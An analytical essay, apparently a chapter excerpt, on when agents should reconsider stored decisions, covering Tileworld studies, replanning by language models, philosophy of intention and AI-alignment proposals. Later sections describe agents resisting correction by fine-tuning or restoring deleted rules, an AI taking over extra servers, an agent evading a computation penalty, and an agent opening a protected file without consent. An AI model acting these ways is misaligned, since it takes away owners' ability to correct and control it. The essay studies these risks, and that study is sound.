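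The advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as the world sped up, but it never became negative. Pollack's explanation is that a slow world offers few new options and plenty of time to think about them, so ignoring options has little benefit. As the world speeds up, deliberation takes up more of the time available for acting. In a very fast world, an agent completes so few tasks that missing a good one matters more. Making an already committed agent even more committed didn't improve its score.

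Differences between the studies may explain why Pollack's results seem to conflict with the finding that cautious agents do better in fast-changing worlds. Schut and Wooldridge found this advantage most clearly when planning took no time, whereas deliberation in Pollack's world used up time the agent needed. Her strategy also let the agent interrupt its plan for options that looked important enough, so even a committed agent could have a trigger for reconsidering. The two studies also measured the rate of change differently, so her fastest world may not have been fast enough for cautious agents to do better.

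### Agents that choose when to reconsider

The designer has to pick a bold or a cautious agent before knowing how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an adaptive agent that decides for itself, using Russell and Wefald's idea of treating deliberation as an action with its own value. It carries on with its plan as long as:

distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

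Suppose the agent is 6 squares from its hole and the average distance is 10. If it estimates that one new hole has appeared, the right side is 10, which is more than 6, so it keeps going. If it estimates that two have appeared, the right side is 5, which is less than 6, so it deliberates, because one of the new holes is probably nearer.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness became about the same as the bold agent's. Schut and Wooldridge still consider the adaptive agent better because it made far fewer moves. Making fewer moves is an advantage only if moving uses up something valuable, such as battery power. All the agents had the same number of time steps, so the adaptive agent must have spent more of them planning or standing still.

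The adaptive agent estimates how many new holes have appeared from their average rate and the time since it last deliberated, rather than responding to particular holes. It therefore deliberates on a kind of schedule, with shorter intervals when the world changes faster or the target is further away. Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent a correct, constant rate, so they avoided having to estimate h. Their agent would reconsider too seldom if the world sped up and its rate wasn't updated.

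They also found that the agent reconsidered earlier in its plans when planning took longer. Under the interval formula, it should reconsider later, because a higher c makes the best interval longer. They point out that more can change while the agent is planning, but their rule doesn't include planning time as a cost. Longer planning increases the estimated number of new holes, so the agent deliberates sooner even if deliberating isn't worth the time. The result therefore isn't good evidence that agents should reconsider more often when planning is slow.

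Cariani criticises the rule for ignoring how many points each hole is worth and how close the new holes are. He also points out that it would fail if the task changed, for example if the agent had to reach a target score as soon as possible. Van Zee and Icard later modelled the Tileworld as a Markov decision process and developed several other strategies for deciding when to reconsider.

### Replanning by language models

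Language-model agents face the same choice during long tasks. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, write a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. They ran each version 100 times in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and 100 times on a task in which the agent explores a network it can only partly see. In both, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. They found a similar pattern with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text adventure.

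The reason differs from the one in the Tileworld. Both main environments pause while the model plans, so frequent planning didn't use up time for acting. On the network task, the agent that planned at every step went back over its own path most often. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that each new plan may differ from the last for no good reason, so the agent keeps abandoning goals it has partly achieved. Replanning can therefore disrupt the agent's progress as well as use computation, and an agent that considers only token use will set its replanning interval too short.

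Telling the model to "plan only when necessary" didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues instead trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They first had it imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model planned at varying intervals, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for the tokens used for planning. In Crafter, the trained model scored about the same as the untrained larger model (0.387 versus 0.379) but wrote 85% fewer tokens, so the main gain was in computation.

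Reinforcement learning also seemed to make the agent better at deciding when to drop a plan. In assessments by a separate language model, the share of plans the agent appropriately replaced rose from 35% after imitation alone to 41%, and the share it completed rose from 16% to 20%. These improvements are small and depend on that model correctly identifying which replacements were appropriate.

Larger token penalties made the model write fewer plans without much loss in its score. Paglieri and colleagues think it had learned to act well without writing its plans out. They found that a person could steer the trained model by writing plans for it, and that it collected diamonds with this help but never without it. They argue that an agent must keep using explicit plans for people to be able to guide it this way. A penalty on planning could therefore make an agent harder to redirect while barely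 changing its score in an unchanged game, so its trainers would need to test it with new instructions to detect the problem.

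## Whether an agent should act on decisions it no longer weighs

An agent that rarely reconsiders its decisions spends most of its time acting on conclusions it isn't currently weighing. This may work well on average, but philosophers have asked whether it is rational at the moment of acting, when the agent could think again but doesn't.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is the classic defence of standing by a decision. Suppose Nadia decides in March to move to Leeds in June for a new job. On Bratman's account, her intention is part of a larger plan. It settles where she will live, so she can look for a flat and book a van. It also rules out options that don't fit, such as a summer course in Bristol, and lets her employer and her landlord rely on her. She would lose these benefits if she reopened the question every morning, so Bratman holds that agents should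 be reluctant to reconsider their intentions, though they should sometimes do so.

Bratman doesn't think that Nadia's intention is an extra reason to prefer Leeds. If it were, she could make a foolish move reasonable just by deciding on it. The argument for standing by her decision therefore needs other premises:

- Deliberating again would take time and effort.
- Her deliberation in March was sound.
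- Nothing relevant has changed since then.

If all three are true, deliberating again would use resources and almost certainly give the same answer. The AI researcher Nate Soares applied this reasoning to people who keep doubting their choice of career, advising them to deliberate thoroughly once, and then not again until they learn something that would have changed the result.

### Testing the premises

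Reconsidering takes effort, but Nadia needn't start from scratch. Soares recommends building a model when first deliberating, then updating it with new evidence. If Nadia worked out in March that Leeds would leave her £4,000 a year better off, she can quickly see that a rent increase of £1,500 doesn't change the answer. When updating is that easy, the effort of deliberating is a weak reason to ignore new evidence.

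The drawbacks of reconsidering a decision are also different from the drawbacks of changing it, though they are easy to confuse. Nadia would let down her employer and lose her deposit if she backed out, but not if she thought it over and confirmed her choice. The two are linked only for agents that tend to change course without good reason whenever they reconsider, as Paglieri and colleagues' language model seemed to do when it replanned at every step.

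It is harder to tell whether the first deliberation was sound. Reaching the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove that it was, and waiting for new information won't expose every mistake. If Nadia added up her costs wrongly, she already has all the facts she needs to find the error. Soares allows for this by treating a sense of having reasoned badly as grounds for thinking again, even if the person can't yet explain what went wrong. He doesn't count mere discomfort with uncertainty, but he admits that the two feelings are hard to tell apart.

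He suggests that people ask whether deliberating again could improve their choice enough to justify the effort. Suppose Nadia made her decision after a week of bad sleep, when she had a 60% chance of choosing the better city. Now that she is rested, her chance would be 80%. If choosing the wrong city would lose her 10, deliberating again gains her 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, so she should do it if the effort would lose her less than 2.

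Nadia also has to check to be sure that nothing relevant has changed, and even a reliable trigger can miss a change that happens in small steps. Suppose Leeds was ahead by 20 points on Nadia's scale in March, and each week brings a minor disappointment worth 3 points. None would reverse her decision on its own, so she dismisses each one. After seven weeks they add up to 21 points, and a fresh deliberation would favour staying. She could avoid this by keeping a running total.

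Nadia's priorities may also change. If she now cares less about salary and more about living near her sister, the decision can be out of date even if every fact about Leeds is the same as in March.

### Temptation

An agent sometimes has good reason not to reconsider a decision, even if reconsidering takes no effort. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton discusses resolutions, which are intentions that people form to withstand later inclinations. Suppose a man resolves on Sunday to go running every morning. At six on Tuesday it is dark and raining. If he reconsiders, he will probably conclude that missing one run doesn't matter. Holton argues that temptation can change what a person judges best, as well as what they want. He therefore thinks of weakness of will as giving up a resolution too easily, whereas philosophers have traditionally defined it as acting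 against one's best judgement.

Suppose the runner's judgement is right 80% of the time on Sundays and 60% of the time on cold mornings, and the two judgements are independent. Sunday's judgement favours running by 4 to 1, and Tuesday's favours staying in bed by 1.5 to 1. Together they still favour running by about 2.7 to 1. Tuesday's deliberation therefore can't rationally change his choice, so it has no value even if it takes no time or effort. The danger is that he will act on Tuesday's answer and forget Sunday's.

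He makes all his cold-morning judgements in the same warm bed, so they are not independent. If they were, four in favour of bed would outweigh Sunday's judgement, since 1.5⁴ is about 5. Counting them separately is the same mistake as rerunning the delivery robot's calculation on a faulty map.

This defence also protects bad resolutions. If the runner's knee hurts, he may dismiss the pain as another excuse. Holton accepts that a person should reconsider when a change in circumstances defeats the resolution's purpose. But the runner has to distinguish such a change from an excuse just when his judgement is least reliable. It would help if he decided on Sunday which events should make him reconsider, such as pain lasting more than a day, and which shouldn't, such as rain.

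### Stopping while still uncertain

Sound deliberation doesn't always end in confidence. According to a recent philosophical account of hard choices, a person making one evaluates both how the options compare and whether reducing uncertainty is worth deliberating for longer. When it isn't, the person intentionally stops and takes whichever option is ahead. The person is no more certain than before, but now accepts a higher level of uncertainty.

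Someone who stops deliberating can go from undecided to decided without learning anything new about the options. In the same way, a change in the rules can turn a tie into a win. In the swimming relay between Oxford and Cambridge across the English Channel, a gap of less than two minutes counts as a dead heat, as happened in 2014. Without that rule, Cambridge would have won with the same swim.

The argument for this account starts from how effortful hard choices feel, which is difficult to explain if a decision simply follows once the evidence is clear enough. Studies of how animals decide when to stop foraging give the account some indirect support.

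If the account is right, an agent's reasons for stopping may have nothing to do with the option it chose. Suppose Nadia was still unsure in March but stopped deliberating and picked Leeds because her employer wanted an answer by Friday. If the employer then gives her another month, she no longer has that reason to stop, even though nothing about Leeds has changed. An agent that stores a decision should therefore also store how sure it was and why it stopped.

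### The rule-worship objection

Even if a policy of not reconsidering gives the best results on average, the agent would sometimes do better by departing from it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised this problem in 1956 for rule utilitarians, who judge acts by whether they follow rules that produce good results when people generally follow them. Smart argued that keeping a rule is mere "rule worship" if someone knows that breaking it would do more good on a particular occasion.

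One reply is that the agent doesn't know which cases are the exceptions. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 stored decisions are stale. Checking a decision loses 1 unit of value, and correcting a stale one gains 10. Checking them all would lose 100 units and gain 50, so the agent does better to leave them alone. This is a good reason not to look for exceptions that are rare and hard to find, but it doesn't justify ignoring one the agent has already found. If a friend shows Nadia that the Leeds employer is about to go bankrupt, she can't defend going by saying that she rarely gains from reconsidering.

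The runner's case needs a different reply because he thinks today is an exception to his resolution. He should stick to the resolution because that belief is unreliable.

Neither reply helps with a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, whether or not you later drink. You would be richer if you were someone who forms such intentions and carries them out. But by the afternoon, you will know that drinking can only make you ill. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention at all.

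David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to drink the toxin, because adopting and carrying out the plan leaves you better off than you would have been without it. Bratman disagreed, and in a later essay he proposed asking how the agent would feel at the end of the plan. The runner will be glad if he ran and sorry if he didn't, so he should stick to his resolution. Someone who has drunk the toxin has no such reason to be glad. This test separates the two cases well, but it may too easily justify sticking to old decisions. People adapt to their circumstances, so after twenty years in the wrong career, a person may be glad to have stayed.

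### Whether a habitual act is done for a reason

David, the shopper who takes the nearest undented can of chickpeas, may not be thinking about dinner when he reaches for the can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines a motivating reason as one that, in the agent's eyes, counts in favour of the act. Such a reason is a premise in the practical reasoning, "if any", that leads to the act. The words "if any" allow for David buying chickpeas for the sake of dinner without reasoning about it first.

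*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* draws a stricter distinction between actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable and actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Only the second kind are done for reasons. If David's hand goes to the shelf because that has always been sensible, but he has no view about it now, his act is intelligent but unreflective.

A reason can also explain an act without being the agent's reason for doing it. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of someone who misses a lecture by oversleeping. Oversleeping explains the absence, but it was not the person's reason for missing the lecture. Sandis adds that a robot's programming and surroundings together explain what it does. Similarly, the delivery robot's old calculation explains why it takes road A today, but the robot may no longer be taking road A because that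 road is better.

The devaluation test suggests that an agent acts for a reason if it would stop on learning that the reason no longer held. The runner refuses to weigh the rain, but he would stay in if a doctor told him to rest his knee, so he meets this standard. By the same standard, people can still be acting for reasons when they follow decisions they haven't weighed for years.

### An agent that rewrites its own defaults

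An artificial agent might be able to turn its considered judgements into automatic behaviour and still correct that behaviour later. In *Free agents*, Campolo (2023) describes an agent that could in principle do this. He calls an agent free if its own reasoning can change what it values. The designer gives it an initial score for each state of the world. By acting, the agent learns what its actions do. It also learns to use mental actions, such as storing and comparing information, which it can combine into reasoning. The conclusions it reaches can then change the scores.

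Campolo uses the example of a robot to explain how reasoning could come to guide action. The robot starts out following fixed rules. Its programmers also give it the belief that yellow is the most important colour, but at first this belief has no effect on its actions. A monitor compares the robot's actions with its beliefs about value. When the monitor detects that the robot has chosen red shoes over yellow ones, it saves "choose yellow" as the response to that situation. The next time the situation arises, the monitor forces the robot to choose yellow, then overwrites the old rule so that choosing yellow becomes the default. In a free agent, the beliefs about value would come from its own reasoning.

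Once the default has changed, the robot chooses yellow without weighing anything, but its choice matches its values. Campolo compares this to a person suppressing an old habit and forming a new one.

How well this works depends on the monitor, which Campolo says would miss many conflicts. If it detects a given conflict 10% of the time, a mistake the robot makes every day will last about ten days on average, but one it makes once a year will last about ten years. The monitor also needs data on the results of the robot's actions. If road A develops potholes, "take road A" conflicts with the aim of protecting fragile goods, but the monitor can't detect the conflict unless it has data on the potholes.

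Campolo also points out that an agent may never learn to reason if its environment is so simple that reasoning brings no advantage. It would then keep pursuing the goals its designer gave it. An agent whose defaults have long worked well might have a milder version of this problem, because it would have had little practice at questioning them.

*Free agents* contains no experiments, and in 2025 Campolo added that his model leaves many details unspecified. One reader objected that the model has no way to represent uncertainty. If so, the agent can't mark a default as adopted on weak evidence. Another reader argued that the initial evaluation matters more than Campolo allows, because teaching people without empathy about other people's values may only make them better at manipulation. Campolo replied that he expects free agents' values to converge somewhat, but doesn't know how far.

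### Correcting values and correcting actions

Campolo expects free agents to be harder to change by fine-tuning (brief further training), because their values would rest on many beliefs that support each other. He admits that this could be a practical disadvantage but welcomes it overall, since it would also make the agents harder to misuse. But the same resistance would hinder an owner trying to fix a mistake.

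What happens after a correction depends on which part of the agent the owner changes:

| What the owner changes | Agent that only stores actions | Agent with Campolo's monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The default action | The new action lasts | The monitor may notice a conflict with the agent's values and restore the old action |
| The agent's values | The old action continues | The old action continues until the monitor notices the conflict |
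| Both | The new action lasts | The new action lasts |

With a monitor, an agent's habits eventually follow changes to its values, but a change made only to the habits may not last. Wang and colleagues described something similar in agents that rederived a deleted rule from their old records. Without a monitor, an agent could accept new values, describe them accurately when asked, and still act on decisions it made under the old ones. Testing its stated values would miss this, so the owner also needs to test its behaviour.

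### Learned routines and open-ended planning

Fixed responses can also make an agent safer. If the delivery robot can only choose between road A and road B, its owner can inspect everything it might do. A robot that plans from scratch might choose a route its owner hasn't inspected, such as one through somebody's garden.

In an unfinished online dialogue, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss whether this kind of safety could last in a highly capable AI system. Their example is a system that can carry out a six-month machine-learning research project. MacDermott thinks it might do so by combining habits of thought from its training. It could understand how to break into a server and take over more processors but never consider doing so, because it had learned to consider only ordinary research methods when planning. He argues that how much a system knows is separate from how much of that knowledge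 it uses to pursue goals. For example, it might plan its chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

Gillen replies that research constantly requires people to notice what they lack, get it and use it, so a system that had practised this in thousands of situations would probably do it in new ones. He claims that any truly original six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than getting extra processors does. He grants that "different" needs a better definition here, and MacDermott says he has no refutation.

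They also disagree about what makes a system more capable. MacDermott thinks systems improve largely by storing more useful computation, so a very capable system might depend on stored habits more than a weak one does. Gillen thinks that if those habits together produce planning that can handle unexpected obstacles, people should expect the whole system to behave like a planner.

Both sides rely on intuitions about how learning generalises, not on experiments. But Gillen's example suggests that an agent isn't safe just because it acts from habit. The habit could be "find out what you lack and get it", which applies almost everywhere and is therefore less safe than a narrow habit such as "take road A".

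### Charging an agent for thinking

A designer could try to limit an agent's planning by penalising it for thinking. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers agents whose thinking is part of the world they act in, such as a program running on a physical chip. Their goals can therefore include using less computation. The hope is that such an agent will settle for a reasonable plan instead of searching for an extreme one that exploits a flaw in its instructions.

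The essay illustrates the idea with a slot machine. Each ticket costs *c* and carries a random number between 0 and 1, and the player can cash in only the highest one. If the best ticket so far is *x*, another ticket raises it by (1 − x)²/2 on average, so the player should stop once *x* reaches 1 − √(2c). If tickets cost 0.02, the player should stop at 0.8 or above, which takes five tickets on average. If they cost 0.08, the threshold falls to 0.6, which takes two and a half. Because each ticket costs money, a player that maximises its expected payoff behaves like a satisficer.

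The main worry is that the agent will evade the penalty, for example by having another computer do its thinking. The essay suggests that the penalty might partly prevent this, because an agent penalised for every search will often take the first acceptable action it finds, which may not be an evasive one. But this protection can fail over time. If the agent has a 1% chance of finding an escape at each step, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 steps and a 99% chance within 500. After a complete escape, it goes back to searching without restraint. A partial escape reduces the penalty on thinking, which makes further escapes more likely, so the agent's behaviour could change suddenly. The essay's author doesn't expect a simple version of the penalty to work.

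Even a penalty that the agent can't evade can delay the discovery of a wrong decision. Under the earlier formula for scheduled checks, quadrupling the cost of a check doubles the best interval between checks, so a delivery robot that used to check its decision every 10 days would now do so every 20. The penalty also doesn't distinguish between mild and extreme plans that the agent has already stored, because reusing an extreme plan takes no more thought than reusing a mild one.

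### Moral rules as stored agreements

A designer could try to match the amount of thought to the case instead of discouraging thought in general. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for moral decisions. Contractualists hold that people with different values should act on the agreements they would reach under fair and ideal conditions. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of effort, so Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems use a range of approximations. A system could bring the affected people together to bargain, simulate their bargaining, or apply a rule stored from earlier bargains.

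In one version of their proposal, the system chooses the method *m* with the highest value of:

E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, each Δu is one person's gain from it compared with not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone, because the product is zero if anyone gains nothing.

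Suppose that following a rule gives each of two people a gain of 1, for a product of 1. Simulating a bargain gives the same result in ordinary cases, but in unusual ones it gives gains of 3 and 2, for a product of 6. We subtract 0.1 for the effort of following the rule and 1 for the effort of simulating the bargain. If 10% of cases are unusual, the rule is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on average and the simulation is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 0.5, so the system should follow the rule. It should simulate the bargain if more than 18% of cases are unusual.

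The formula's recommendation can depend on the units used to measure gains and costs. Halving the units doubles every gain and cost but quadruples the product of two gains. With 10% unusual cases, the rule is then worth 3.8 and the simulation 4.0, which changes the recommendation. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one possible version, but any usable version would need a principled way to compare costs with the product.

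They also tested four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They first developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the easy stories, the stranger offers less than $20 for serious damage, such as breaking every window. In the hard ones, the stranger offers more than $1 million for something trivial, such as sticking plastic forks in the lawn. The main test had 240 cases about AI agents, half easy and half hard. In one, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file when it can't reach the research collaborator whose permission it needs.

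Levine and colleagues gave each case to the models with four different prompts:

| What the prompt asked for | Easy cases | Hard cases | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A yes or no answer | Nearly perfect | Clearly less accurate | Very few |
| Applying obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Few |
| Simulating a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | The most |
| Choosing between rules and bargaining | Nearly perfect | Between the rules and bargaining prompts | Between the rules and bargaining prompts |

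When the models could choose, they tended to use rules in easy cases and bargaining in hard ones. Having the choice seemed to help o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. This is evidence that a prompt can get a model to vary its effort sensibly from case to case.

The result is much weaker evidence that the models made better moral decisions. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, based on what would benefit everyone involved. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. Models prompted to look for mutual benefit were therefore likely to score well, while models prompted to consider only rules were likely to fail the hard cases.

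The experiment also didn't test what happens to stored decisions over time, because the models were given each case separately. Levine and colleagues argue that a system that treated its rules as stored agreements could update them when the facts changed. It would simulate a new bargain and store the resulting rule. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m. to protect people's sleep, but if every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban protects nobody. This is a plausible answer to rule worship, since the system could take each rule's purpose into account. But it would still have to detect that a case was unusual before simulating a new bargain.

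An agent that simulates a collaborator's agreement also doesn't have their actual consent. Suppose the agent gains 1 for everyone by opening the protected file when the absent collaborator would have agreed, and does harm worth 30 when the collaborator would have refused. If its simulations are right 95% of the time, opening the file loses 0.55 on average. It would need to be right about 97% of the time to break even. An owner who can't verify that the agent is this accurate has good reason to make it keep the rule against opening the file, even when the agent has worked out that breaking the rule would be better.
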